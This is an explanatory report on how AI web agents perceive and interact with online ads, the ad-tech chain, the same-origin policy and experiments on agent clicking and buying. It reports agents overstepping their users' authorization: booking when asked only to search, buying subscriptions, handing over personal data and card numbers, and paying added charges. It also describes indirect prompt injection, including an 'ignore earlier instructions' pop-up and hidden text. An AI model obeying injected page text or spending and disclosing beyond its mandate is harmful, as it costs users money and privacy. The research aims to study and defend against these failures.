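# AI web agents and online advertisements: security and trust problems

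## How web agents read a page and how ads get onto it

A web agent is a program in which a language model reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates to carry out a task for its user, such as booking a hotel. Some agents are built into a browser, like Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, both released in 2025. Others control an ordinary browser from outside, like the open-source Browser Use, or run in it as an extension, like Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. The pages they open were designed for people, and advertising shown to those people funds much of the web. An agent may read the ads along with the rest of the page, often while logged in to its user's accounts. The user, who would have ignored a banner ad or noticed that it looked odd, may not be watching.

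### What the model gets to see

An agent works in a loop. The software around the model, called the harness, captures the page's current state and sends it to the model along with the user's task and the earlier steps. The model outputs an action, such as clicking or typing. The harness performs the action in the browser and captures the page again, and the loop continues until the model marks the task as finished. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) sorts agents by whether the harness captures the page's underlying structure, a picture of the page, or both.

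Villa and Tan (2026) point out in *Prismata* that the same click command might complete a purchase, reply to a review or open a sponsored ad, depending on which element it names. Much therefore depends on how the page is presented to the model, and even a single banner can be presented in different ways. For *Are AI Agents Interacting with Online Ads?*, Stöckl and Nitu (2025) built a mock booking site with a banner for a Paris hotel, offering a Valentine's discount and a booking button. The banner's wording was ordinary page text in one version and existed only in the pixels of an image in another, with a clickable button laid over the image.

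An agent that reads the DOM (Document Object Model, the tree of elements and text from which a browser draws a page) gets the exact wording of the text banner. It can also get the link behind the button and the surrounding markup, where a class name may show that the block is an ad. The DOM also contains elements that the page hides from human view. It doesn't contain the wording inside the image version of the banner unless someone supplied a text description. The other drawback of the DOM is its length. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), whose author runs a company that makes such agents, gives the example of one form field that takes more than 100 lines of HTML.

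The accessibility tree is a much shorter version of the page, a simplified list of controls and labels that browsers build for screen readers. It reduces Vardanyan's form field to a few lines, each with a reference number that the model can use in its reply. The text banner would become something like a heading, a price and a button, without the colours and borders that let a person recognise it as an ad. The tree also relies on labels that many site builders leave out, so the image banner might shrink to a single button with no name.

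A model working from a screenshot can read the words in the image and see how the banner sits on the page, but it cannot see the address behind the button or anything below the visible part of the page. It also has to work out the screen coordinates to click, which can be hard. When Vardanyan tried Atlas in October 2025, Atlas sometimes needed several minutes to pick a day from a calendar whose cells were 24 pixels wide.

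Some harnesses therefore draw numbered boxes over the clickable elements before passing on the screenshot, and the model responds with a command such as "click 5". This works for the hotel banner because the model can read the picture and the button has a number. On a page with hundreds of clickable elements, the labels overlap and make the screenshot unreadable. Many agents combine a text view with a picture, so an ad can reach the model through either one. In other experiments, agents ignored image-only ads, though in Stöckl and Nitu's runs they still clicked the image banner.

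### How the banner reaches the page

Suppose the hotel wants its banner on real websites. It enters the ad in a buying platform such as Google Ads, with the price it is willing to pay. The website owner, or publisher, uses an ad server to manage the ad space on its pages. An ad exchange connects the two. Jenner & Block's *U.S. et al. v. Google LLC* explains that the exchange collects and ranks bids from many buying tools almost instantly. The winning ad goes to the visitor's browser while the page is loading, so the publisher may never have seen it. Google operates at every stage of this process. In April 2025 a US federal court found it liable for monopolizing the exchanges and the publishers' ad servers, according to Simpson Thacher's *District Court Rules Google Is a Monopolist in Ad Tech* (2025).

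Advertisers don't always pay for the same event that earns the publisher money. Many advertisers pay only when someone clicks, or when a click leads to a sale or a sign-up. AdSense, Google's ad network for websites, used to pay publishers mainly per click too, but *Updates to how publishers monetize with AdSense* (Taylor, 2023) announced a move to payment per impression, or view. Google Ads keeps about 15% of the advertiser's spending on average, and the publisher receives 80% of the rest. The publisher therefore gets about 68 cents of each advertising dollar, a figure also given in Google's *AdSense revenue share*. With affiliate links, the seller pays the publisher a commission when a visitor buys. A web agent can trigger any of these payments because it can load a page, click and buy.

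Google reviews the ads on its platform. It examines the headline, description, keywords, destination, images and video, according to its *About the ad review process*. Most reviews finish within one business day, and editing an ad starts the process again. Software does much of the work, and people handle the cases that need finer judgment, as Google's *How automation is used in content moderation* describes. The review checks whether an ad complies with Google's advertising policies, but an ad that complies may still be unsafe for a language model to read.

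Ads are only part of what third parties put on a page. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, cites measurements in which third parties appear on 92% of pages, with a median of 66 on the thousand most popular sites. Those third parties load others in turn, so a publisher often does not know who wrote everything on its own page.

### The wall around an ad, and how an agent gets past it

Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops code from one website from reading or controlling content from another. A page's origin is the combination of its scheme (http or https), host name and port number, and a script may access data only if its own origin matches the data's origin on all three (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*). The http and https versions of the same page therefore count as different origins.

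A publisher puts an ad behind this wall by loading it from a different origin in an iframe, a small page within the page. The hotel's code can draw its banner and respond to clicks, but it cannot read the visitor's form entries or alter the checkout button next to the ad. SafeFrame is the advertising industry's standard container for this. According to Google's *Understanding SafeFrame and managing your settings*, Google Ad Manager turns it on by default for many ad types.

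Even without an agent, the same-origin policy does not always separate ads from the page. Publishers can turn off SafeFrame and have commercial reasons to do so, because full-page ad formats need access to the page and ads may load faster without SafeFrame. The ad may then run with the page's origin, in which case the policy does not separate the two. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) notes that advertising scripts a publisher loads directly into the page also share its origin.

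When an agent is using the browser, even a properly framed ad's text can reach the model, because the harness may gather the visible text from the page and its frames and pass all of it to the model as one input. As Iqbal observes, a third-party ad and the site's own checkout button are then both just text. The browser still prevents the ad's code from pressing the button, but the ad's text may still persuade a model that has the user's permission to press it. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy because it uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none.

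One fix would be to label each piece of text with its origin before the model reads it, but the browser's own records are a poor basis for those labels. Iqbal found that, on 1,270 real pages, the browser's standard method attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself because outside scripts had written them directly into the page.

The mixing happens even without an attacker. Wang and colleagues put a page containing synthetic private data in a frame inside another page, then asked an agent to summarize the whole page and write the summary into a text box on the outer page. They used BrowserOS, an open-source browser with an agent, and three OpenAI models, the newest being GPT-5.4. In every run, the agent copied data from the frame into the outer page. When the agent instead visited the two pages one after the other, with no hostile text on either, it leaked no data.

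Commercial agents differ in how much of the page they merge. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browser agents in January and February 2026 and concluded that in several of them the same-origin policy is now only as strong as the model's resistance to hostile text. They warn that a malicious ad frame could use the agent to steal from the page around it, although their working attack, on Atlas, went from the outer page into a frame. Google has designed Chrome's agent to hide frames unrelated to the task, including ads, from the model, but the first version used a simpler scheme, according to Parker (2025) in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. Even the full design would miss an ad that a script writes into the main page, because that ad has the site's own origin.

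### Indirect prompt injection and how researchers count it

Indirect prompt injection is hostile text placed in content an agent reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. The attacker plants the text for someone else's agent to find, rather than typing it to the model as in direct injection. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) notes that databases solved the problem by separating code from data, whereas a language model receives one sequence of tokens with no such boundary. Developers can train a model to rank its user's wishes above the text of a web page, but this gives the model a preference without separating instructions from page text. Ads suit an attacker well because the ad platform delivers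 the planted text.

Researchers measure the damage with two rates. The task success rate is the share of test runs in which the agent completes the user's task. The attack success rate is the share in which it does what the attacker wanted, which in many experiments means clicking the ad. Villa and Tan ran an agent using the small model GPT-5.4-mini on a set of test websites, and it completed 29.9% of tasks without attacks. When they added pop-ups resembling ads, the attack success rate averaged 85.5% over three kinds of pop-up, and task success fell to 4.5%.

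The attack success rate and the task completion rate need not add up to 100%. When a pop-up offered a fake shortcut, the agent clicked it in 63.9% of runs and finished the user's task in 11.2%, so it did neither in at least roughly a quarter of runs. An agent can also click the pop-up and still finish the task. A high attack success rate should therefore be read alongside the definition of success, since clicking a bad link may do the user no harm or a great deal.

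### Four ways an ad can go wrong

Prompt injection, in which the agent obeys an instruction in an ad, is the simplest failure and gets most of the attention. One of Villa and Tan's pop-ups contained text instructing the agent to ignore its earlier instructions. Without their defence, the agent clicked the pop-up in every run and completed none of its user's tasks.

An agent can also go wrong on a page that contains no instructions, because it believes something false. Iqbal describes a test that sent Comet to a fake Walmart online shop to buy an Apple Watch. Sometimes the agent entered the user's stored address and card details and paid within seconds, without asking the user first. The test was about a fake shop rather than an ad, but an ad could easily send an agent to one. A filter that looks for hidden commands would find little on such a page.

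Honest ads also cause trouble when an agent treats a request to look for something as permission to buy it. Three of Stöckl and Nitu's ten tasks asked the agent only to "find" or "look for" a hotel. On the site with the text banner, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, still completed 14 reservations in the 30 runs of those tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash completed four and Claude 3.7 Sonnet none. These counts include hotels the agents picked from the ordinary listings, but across all ten tasks two-thirds of GPT-4o's bookings came through the banner.

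In the remaining case, the advertiser loses because the agent generates views or clicks that reflect no real interest. With the image banner, Gemini 2.0 Flash clicked the booking button and immediately abandoned that path in 16% of runs. An advertiser paying by the click could be charged for each of those visits unless the ad platform recognized them as automated. Such visits are hard to recognize because agents use real browsers. When Wang and colleagues tested seven agents against the bot detection of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, it caught one.

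## Experiments on whether agents click ads, and what they sign up for

In 2025, researchers at the University of Applied Sciences Upper Austria and a partner company published two experiments on how agents treat ordinary ads, with no attacker involved. The first used Stöckl and Nitu's hotel site. For the follow-up, *Machine-Readable Ads* (Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl, 2025), the researchers cloned the website of an Austrian newspaper, the *Tiroler Tageszeitung*, and filled it with banners, videos, cookie notices and subscription offers.

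Both experiments used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash in Browser Use, which gives the model the page's structure, and OpenAI's Operator, which worked from screenshots. All of these are now old. OpenAI released Operator's successor, ChatGPT Agent, in July 2025 (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, 2025). No published study appears to have repeated either experiment with models released in 2026. The closest later tests used models from late 2025 on different sites and tasks.

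### A hotel ad that suited the request

Stöckl and Nitu wrote ten prompts, such as "Book a romantic luxury holiday for me", and ran each one ten times per agent. The banner advertised Boutique Hotel L'Amour, a villa in Paris, with a champagne reception, a candlelit dinner and a night for €202 instead of €289. The search results included a sponsored listing for another French hotel, Château Romance & Spa. L'Amour also had an ordinary listing, so an agent could book it without clicking the banner.

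The table gives the number of clicks in 100 runs, first with the banner's wording as page text and then with the wording inside an image.

| Agent | Banner, text version | Sponsored listing, text version | Banner, image version | Sponsored listing, image version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59 | 12 | 18 | 44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 0 | 27 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29 | 3 | 47 | 4 |
| Operator | 47 | 20 | not reported | not reported |

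With the text banner, most clicks led to a booking. GPT-4o completed 84 bookings: 56 through the banner, nine through the sponsored listing and 19 through ordinary listings. Claude completed 70, with 51 through the banner and 19 through ordinary listings. Gemini completed 43, including 29 through the banner. Operator booked a hotel in all 100 runs, but its total is hard to compare with the others because it is designed to work interactively with its user.

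These are very high rates for a banner ad, but the advertised hotel suited most of the prompts. Seven of the ten asked for something "romantic", and others mentioned Valentine's Day or Paris. For the two prompts that asked for a cheap holiday or the cheapest one, the models chose the unadvertised Landhotel Rosengarten, at €139 a night, in 90 to 100% of runs. Every version of the site had ads, so we can't tell how many bookings the banner caused. An agent that read only the ordinary listings might also have picked L'Amour for a romantic trip to Paris.

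Clicks were also a poor measure of the banner's influence. When the wording moved into an image, Claude's banner clicks fell from 59 to 27. But Claude also picked L'Amour 24 times from the ordinary listings, citing the banner's content each time, so it chose the hotel about as often as before. An advertiser paying per click would have paid less than half as much for nearly the same number of bookings.

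The other models reacted differently to the same change. GPT-4o mostly switched from L'Amour to the sponsored château, even in seven of the ten runs that asked for a hotel in Paris. Gemini clicked the banner more often and completed 70 bookings, up from 43. It is hard to draw a general rule about picture ads from these results.

Words inside an image can still affect an agent's choice. For the two Valentine's Day prompts, Stöckl and Nitu put the Valentine's wording into the sponsored listing's picture. Claude then chose the château in eight of 20 runs and Operator in 12 of 20, up from zero for both. GPT-4o's choices of the château rose only from one to three, and Gemini's from zero to two.

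Later work supports the idea that agents are much more likely to click an ad that fits their task. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) gave five models 45 purchases to make on a test shop with a blue banner across the top of the page. No model ever clicked a banner with a stock message. The researchers then had another language model, DeepSeek, write a message to fit the user's task. When the prompt included a one-sentence warning that websites may not be trustworthy, GPT-4o clicked this banner in 34% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 47% and Qwen3-VL-Plus in 21%, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never clicked it. When detailed safety rules replaced the warning, Claude clicked it in 7% of runs and Gemini in 4%, and the other three models never did.

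Shi and colleagues always gave the models a warning or rules, so the test does not show how these models behave without them. GPT-4o had the same warning as GPT-5.1 and still clicked, which suggests that the newer model is harder to distract. But newer models are not all harder to distract. When the personalized message appeared as a pop-up with the short warning in place, Claude Sonnet 4.5 clicked it in every run, while GPT-5.1 clicked it in 2%. The detailed rules, including one to treat ads and pop-ups as unreliable, only reduced Claude's rate to 89%.

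An agent can also pass an ad on to its user without clicking it. Stöckl and Nitu tracked ten phrases from the text banner, such as the hotel's name and the candlelit dinner. Claude's final answers contained 36% of them on average, while GPT-4o's and Gemini's contained about 12%. Assistants seem to leave out most ads when the user asks them to read a page rather than book a hotel. *When Bots Browse*, a 2026 preprint, tested AI assistants on live articles with embedded product references. In its main comparison, nine of ten assistants did not mention a visible sponsored paragraph. Prompt wording again made a difference, with one assistant reporting none of the 15 kinds of embedded reference under a neutral prompt and four under a commercially worded one.

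### What made a banner clickable

The news-site experiment also had ten prompts. Some asked for a subscription, and others asked for coupons, sports news or a summary of reader comments. Three models each ran every prompt ten times, for 300 baseline runs. Operator's runs were separate.

Four of the prompts led towards the site's subscription page. In the 120 runs with those prompts, the three models reached the page 79 times through an "Order Now" ad strip fixed to the bottom of the window. They used the "Subscribe" link in the page header 40 times, and Gemini once entered the address directly. They never clicked the banners at the sides of the page. Operator always used the header link.

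These agents were willing to click an ad, but they passed over the side banners. To find out why, Nitu and colleagues removed the bottom strip and changed the side banners' markup, leaving the header link in place. The side banners led to the same subscription page as the header link. The table gives the number of runs out of ten in which each model clicked a side banner.

| Side banner | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
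|---|---|---|---|
| Image inside a link | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with a button drawn in the image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Image with a real HTML button laid over it | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Description in a custom data attribute | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Description in ARIA attributes | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Hidden text marked as presentational | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Screen-reader text that screen readers are told to skip | 0 | 3 | 10 |
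| Off-screen text that screen readers can read | 9 | 10 | 10 |

No model clicked the linked image, though a person could have clicked it with a mouse. Drawing a button in the image made no difference, even with a full sentence inviting the reader to click, but adding a real HTML button over the image did. This fits the hotel experiment, where agents clicked an image banner that also had a real button. Operator ignored the side banners in every version, including the one with the real button, and always went to the header link. Nitu and colleagues did not test Operator on the descriptions and hidden text.

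The remaining versions replaced the button with text that described the banner as clickable and explained what it offered. The custom data attribute, "data-llm-description", a note in the HTML that browsers do not display, had no effect on any model. Browser Use may not have passed it on, or the models may have ignored it. ARIA attributes, which describe a page's elements to screen readers, produced opposite results in two models, with no clicks from Claude and ten from Gemini. All three models ran in the same harness, so this difference probably comes from the models themselves.

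Ordinary text positioned outside the visible page drew the most clicks, with nine from Claude and ten each from GPT-4o and Gemini. The plain linked image lacked this text, so the comparison changes both where the words appear and the information the model receives. It does not show that agents respond to markup rather than pictures. A fairer test of placement would have put the same sentence on the page in visible type.

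Ten runs per version is also a small sample. An agent that clicks a banner a quarter of the time would still produce no clicks in about one of every 18 batches of ten runs. Seven clicks versus five is therefore almost no evidence that two versions differ, though zero versus ten is convincing.

Position also affected clicks. When both side banners had identical content and real buttons, the models clicked only the left one. Nitu and colleagues infer that agents work through the page from top to bottom and left to right, stopping at the first suitable element. *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (2026) later found that moving an item from the top of a page to the middle or bottom reduced clicks on it for nearly every agent tested, which supports the top-to-bottom part of this inference.

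### How far agents looked

Nitu and colleagues call this early stopping "satisficing", which means settling for the first acceptable answer. To test it, they placed the only banner offering a combined digital and print subscription one screen below the visible part of the page. No model found it, because each chose something less relevant higher up.

They then told the agents to look for any discount codes. Claude found the banner in eight of ten runs and Gemini in one. GPT-4o never reported it, though in one run it mentioned the banner in its reasoning and then gave a worse offer in its answer. When asked for deals, Claude reported seven different offers over ten runs, and the other two models reported four each. Claude was the only model that looked for deals on other pages of the site.

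In the hardest version, agents had to find a coupon for a shop called Tiroler Markt on the tenth page of a feed that kept loading as they scrolled. All 30 runs failed. Claude scrolled down 2.5 times per run on average, GPT-4o 0.8 times and Gemini 0.7 times. The study's abstract states that agents never went beyond two screens. That seems too strong, because Claude scrolled down five times in one run, though this was still far too few to reach the coupon.

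It isn't clear whether the models ignored the lower banners or never received them. Stöckl and Nitu describe Browser Use as giving the model the whole page, including off-screen parts. If it did so on the news site, the models received the banners' text and ignored it, but if the harness sent only the area around the visible screen, they would have had to scroll to find the banners.

Agents can miss information in moving ads because they capture the page at separate moments instead of watching it continuously. One ad was a 12-second video that showed a coupon code for two seconds. GPT-4o caught the code in one run of ten, by luck, and the other two models never did. Operator could see the video but also failed, because the shop's name and the code never appeared in the same frame. When the researchers added a hidden text description, the three models in Browser Use ignored the video and used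 the text.

A rotating carousel ad showed a coupon code on its third slide. Claude got the code in every run, but only because it was slow enough to still be on the page when the slide appeared. The faster models had already left. Operator also got the code every time, by clicking through the slides. Animated ads may therefore be less effective for advertisers when the agents are faster.

### A subscription bought to enter a sweepstake

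In one of the ten tasks, the agent had to look for sweepstakes or contests on the news site and sign up if it found any. The site was advertising 20% off digital subscriptions with a chance to win a trip for two to Jesolo, an Italian beach resort. Entry required a paid subscription. GPT-4o and Claude each subscribed in all ten runs, and Gemini subscribed in seven. In its other three runs, Gemini failed to recognize the offer as a sweepstake.

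Nitu and colleagues call this a "systematic failure in cost-benefit analysis". The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the user had asked to enter and had supplied payment details. In early trials, the models had regularly refused to go through payment steps without these details, so the researchers added fictitious ones to the prompts. They introduced them with the words "My information if you need it", and included an email address, a password, a card number, an expiry date and a security code.

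The researchers supplied card details to separate a model's willingness to pay from its ability to pay. This removed one obstacle, but it also changed what the user seemed to be authorizing, because a model could reasonably take the details as permission to pay for whatever the task required. The early refusals are evidence that these models often stopped at a payment when they had no card.

Still, the user never mentioned spending money. A careful human assistant with the same note and card would probably have come back to say that the sweepstake required a paid subscription. The agents could not pause to ask, because Browser Use ran each task straight through, but they could have ended the run by reporting the price. Instead, they treated the goal as permission to pay. A version of the prompt limited to free contests, or one without the card, would have shown how firmly they did so.

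Two other tasks, which asked for sports news, offer a partial comparison. Some of the most suitable articles were behind the paywall, but no model subscribed to read them. The models gave only the headline or used free articles instead. The paper describes the card details as added to "relevant" prompts in one place and to every prompt in another, so it is unclear whether the prompts for these two tasks included them. If they did, having card details was not enough to make the models subscribe.

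Nitu and colleagues left Operator, the only finished consumer product in the study, out of this comparison because it pauses for the user's confirmation at logins, purchases and subscriptions. They also report that it declined to sign up for any sweepstakes. The ten-out-of-ten results therefore come from models run in a harness with no confirmation step.

Asking the user before every click would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Iqbal proposes that the harness ask only about the riskiest steps, such as those with effects outside the browser. Buying a subscription would be an obvious example.

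In late 2025, Ukani and colleagues tested whether eight commercial agents would go beyond what a user asked. The user asked only for the cheapest price of shoes. One shop page displayed its price but offered a discount in exchange for personal details, which the user had mentioned in an earlier message. Claude Computer Use, an Anthropic tool that controls a whole desktop, and Director, a hosted agent from Browserbase, filled in details including the user's email address, login, sexual orientation and race. Director also gave the credit card number, and Claude Computer Use would have done the same if an override hadn't stopped it. This is better evidence of poor judgment than the sweepstake, because the user hadn't asked either agent to sign up for anything.

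Agents also pay charges they did not choose. In Shi and colleagues' test shop, the site added a donation worth 20% of the item's price to the cart. With only the general warning in the prompt, all five models paid it in every run that reached the cart stage. A rule to check that the cart held only the requested items reduced this to 11–27% of runs. For GPT-5.1, the rule also cut completed purchases from 53% to 9%, though the model sometimes removed the donation and finished the order.

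The same rules were much less effective against an inflated total. When the site raised the price at checkout by 20%, the agents still went ahead in 75 to 100% of runs, even though the rules required them to check the total. GPT-5.1 missed the 20% increase in every run, and began to notice only when the total was at least 50% too high.

### Which plan, and which cookies

Three of the news-site prompts allowed the agent to choose a subscription plan. The site sold Basic, Plus and Plus XL, in rising order of price. Claude subscribed in all 30 runs and took Basic in 24 of them. GPT-4o subscribed in 23 runs, taking Basic in 13 and Plus XL in eight. Gemini subscribed in 27 runs and took Plus XL in 20. In another two, it found a combined digital and print package, the most expensive subscription on the site.

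The user had stated no preference, so none of these choices broke an instruction. But the Basic plan satisfies a request for "a digital subscription" just as well as the most expensive one, and the user pays the difference. These totals also include the sweepstake runs, in which GPT-4o subscribed ten times out of ten. In the other 20 runs, whose prompts mentioned subscribing, it made 13 subscriptions. One of the two prompts used in those 20 runs asked for a subscription only if a free trial was available, which may explain some of the difference.

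Under another prompt, the agent was to keep a subscription only if there was a discount or an extended free trial. Gemini recommended keeping it in all ten runs, Claude in nine and GPT-4o in eight. Nitu and colleagues call Gemini the least conservative of the three, but the site did advertise a discount, so Gemini may have been following the instruction. They don't say whether the offer applied to existing subscribers, which would determine whether keeping the subscription was the right recommendation.

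To test cookie consent, the researchers asked the agents to summarize the main article and showed them three kinds of notice. Each had a button to accept everything, but refusing required an extra step through a settings menu. One notice sat at the bottom of the page and could be ignored. Claude and Gemini still accepted it in all ten runs, while GPT-4o never did. Another notice blocked the page until the visitor made a choice. GPT-4o accepted that one in eight runs, and Claude and Gemini accepted it in all ten. No model opened the detailed settings for any of the notices.

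The third notice used pressure, with an expiring offer and a claim that 97.3% of users chose "full activation". No model accepted it, although the plain notices were easily accepted. This matches a larger comparison by Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025). *SusBench* added manipulative designs to 55 real websites and tested five agents and 29 people. Both groups avoided obvious tricks, such as guilt-inducing wording, more than 85% of the time, but they avoided preselected options, confusing wording and hidden information less than half the time.

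Ukani and colleagues' results suggest that an agent's cookie choices depend on the product as much as on the model. The cookie notices in their tests had equally prominent buttons for accepting and refusing. Claude for Chrome ignored the notice when it could and refused cookies when it had to respond. Amazon's Nova Act accepted cookies whenever the notice covered the page. Comet's built-in ad blocker removed the notices before the agent had to decide. Google's Project Mariner told the user that it was going to accept cookies.

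Browser Use, the harness in both Austrian experiments, handled cookie consent differently depending on the browser it ran. With Chrome, it accepted cookies only when the page withheld its content until the visitor chose. With Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is built on, a preinstalled extension accepted them every time. The Chromium setup also includes the ad blocker uBlock Origin, so anyone who reran the news-site experiment with these defaults could end up testing the extensions, with some ads removed before the model could click them.

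### Text that people cannot see

Nitu and colleagues use their results to recommend that advertisers put real HTML controls on top of image banners, place ads at the top left, add hidden text saying the ad is clickable, use ordinary page elements instead of the browser's own pop-up dialogs, and choose still images over video. Most of these changes are harmless and would make pages easier to use. The hidden text is more troublesome, even though it produced the most clicks.

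There is a good accessibility argument for adding off-screen text to banner ads. Web developers routinely use such text so that screen readers can announce what sighted visitors get from the layout. Nitu and colleagues cite research in which more than half of banner ads lacked meaningful labels or alternative text. An advertiser who described its banners properly would help blind visitors as well as agents.

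Hidden text is also a channel for indirect prompt injection. Ukani and colleagues cite earlier attacks on a research agent through HTML content its user could not see. An agent that relies on an advertiser's invisible description may also follow an attacker's invisible command, and a user looking at the page would see neither. If a harness removes all invisible text as a precaution, it also removes honest descriptions and labels meant for screen readers.

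It is also hard to separate describing an ad from giving an instruction. Text that identifies a banner as a link to the subscription page is a description, but "Click here to order your subscription now", which the researchers drew inside one of the banner images, would be a third party's instruction to the model if an advertiser moved it into hidden text. In the experiment, obeying it would have done no harm, because the user wanted a subscription and the header link led to the same page. The nine and ten clicks out of ten show that hidden text can change an agent's route to something its user asked for. The experiment did not test whether hidden text can draw the agent away from the task.

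Whether people can read the text also matters. Screen readers could read the most effective version, so a blind visitor could have noticed something odd. Another version was marked for screen readers to skip, so only software would read it. With that version, Gemini clicked the banner in all ten runs, GPT-4o in three and Claude in none.

Restricting an agent to what screen readers receive would not fully solve the problem. Iqbal points out that a hidden form field is missing from the accessibility tree, but the browser submits it with the rest of the form. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) reports that content written only for agents is still rare on live websites, so most advertisers have yet to choose a method. A visible button over the banner drew clicks in five to seven runs out of ten, and the user can read its text.

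## Experiments on sponsored labels, position and persuasive design

Sellers on online shops mostly advertise by paying to move an item up the search results, and the shop marks the item "Sponsored". An agent could respond to the higher position or to the label, which may put buyers off. Stöckl and Nitu couldn't separate the two effects on their hotel site because the sponsored label stayed on the same hotel throughout.

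### A shop with shuffled shelves

In 2025, researchers built a mock shop called ACES that could separate the effects of labels from those of position and the products themselves. It has eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, each with eight products drawn from Amazon's public listings. The agent gets a screenshot of the products in two rows of four and picks one to buy. The researchers shuffled the positions, varied the prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly assigned three tags: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (an endorsement from the shop) and a scarcity notice. Because the tags were random, any systematic difference in how often agents picked tagged products comes from the tag, not the product.

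The main trials used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 2025 models, without extended reasoning. The researchers fitted a conditional logit model, a standard tool for studying human shoppers, to nearly 4,000 choices per agent. The model gives each product *i* a score *u_i*, which is the sum of a constant for that product and terms, with fitted coefficients, for each tag, the position, the rating and the logarithms of the price and review count. The probability of choosing product *i* is exp(*u_i*) divided by the sum of exp(*u_j*) over all the products on the page.

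The table shows how each change affects how often the agent picks a product that it would otherwise pick 10% of the time. The figures for the sponsored label, the endorsement and the rating are published, and the rest were calculated in the same way from the fitted coefficients.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
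| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Scarcity notice | 9.3% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Price 10% higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |

All three agents were less likely to choose products labelled as sponsored and much more likely to choose products the shop endorsed. The scarcity notice had no clear effect on Claude or GPT-4.1, but it made Gemini even less likely to choose a product than the sponsored label did.

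### What the label costs a seller

Gemini 2.5 Flash has a sponsored coefficient of −0.263, so a sponsored label multiplies the odds of choosing a product by about 0.77 (*e*^−0.263). This lowers a 10% chance (odds of 0.111) to 7.9% (odds of 0.085).

The label coefficient can also be expressed as an equivalent price increase. Gemini's coefficient on the logarithm of price is −2.190, so a price increase has the same effect as the label when 2.190 times the logarithm of the price ratio equals 0.263. That ratio is 1.13, an increase of about 13%. Gemini would therefore be about as likely to choose a sponsored desk lamp at $50 as an otherwise identical unsponsored one at a little over $56. The standard error on the label coefficient is 0.067, so the equivalent increase could be anywhere from about 6% to 20%.

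By the same calculation, a seller would have to cut the price by about 9% to offset the label with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 17% with GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 has a slightly smaller label coefficient than Gemini, but it is also less sensitive to price, so offsetting the label takes a larger discount. These penalties are small compared with the effects of the other things agents respond to. With Gemini, an extra 0.05 on the star rating would offset the label.

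Position mattered far more for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 than for Gemini. Claude picked one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the second or third column of the top row. A seller whose product moved up from the second row to the first could charge roughly twice as much and keep the same sales with Claude and GPT-4.1, but only 17% more with Gemini.

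Suppose a paid placement moves an item up one row and adds the sponsored label. With Claude or GPT-4.1, the seller gains far more from the move than it loses from the label, while with Gemini the two effects nearly cancel out. The label penalty therefore doesn't show that advertising to agents doesn't work, because it applies to a product whose position is fixed, and sellers buy ads to change that position.

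The bias persisted when the researchers replaced screenshots of the page with a plain text list of products. Claude and GPT-4.1 favoured the first entry, Gemini favoured the third, and all three still penalised sponsored items. Telling the agents to ignore position had little effect. When told to put price first, they became more sensitive to price and less influenced by the endorsement, but some position bias remained.

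### How quickly these habits change

Successive models from the same company can shop differently. In one ACES test, all eight products were identical except that one was 1% cheaper. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to pick the cheaper one in 63.7% of trials, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 21.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 0.5%. But when one product had a slightly better rating instead, the failure rate fell from 57.3% to 6.7% and then rose to 28.7%. Updates also changed which positions the models favoured and how market share was divided among unchanged products.

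These models are all old now, and their lack of reasoning matters. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models at different levels of reasoning effort and compared them with field data on people. The agents looked at more listings than people do, and a low rank reduced a listing's chance of being inspected by less. They were most likely to skip listings in the middle, a pattern that people don't show. Position affected the final choice mainly at low reasoning effort. Users' exposure to position bias may therefore depend on a setting they never see, and low effort is cheaper and faster for whoever runs the agent.

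### Praise in a tool's description

An advertiser that writes the text an agent reads doesn't need to buy an ad slot. Agents often find software tools, such as a weather service or an email sender, in public registries where each provider describes its own product. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, a user request and a pair of tool listings, and required them to call one. The listings differed only in the part under test, such as an added phrase of praise, and each pair appeared in both orders.

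The praise came in four kinds, none of them checkable: superlatives ("A world-class weather forecast tool"), claims of popularity, endorsements by unnamed experts, and promises that users would be delighted. Combining all four raised the rate at which the model picked the praised tool by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. Adding a verifiable specification, such as the resolution of the forecast grid, had about as much effect as adding a single superlative.

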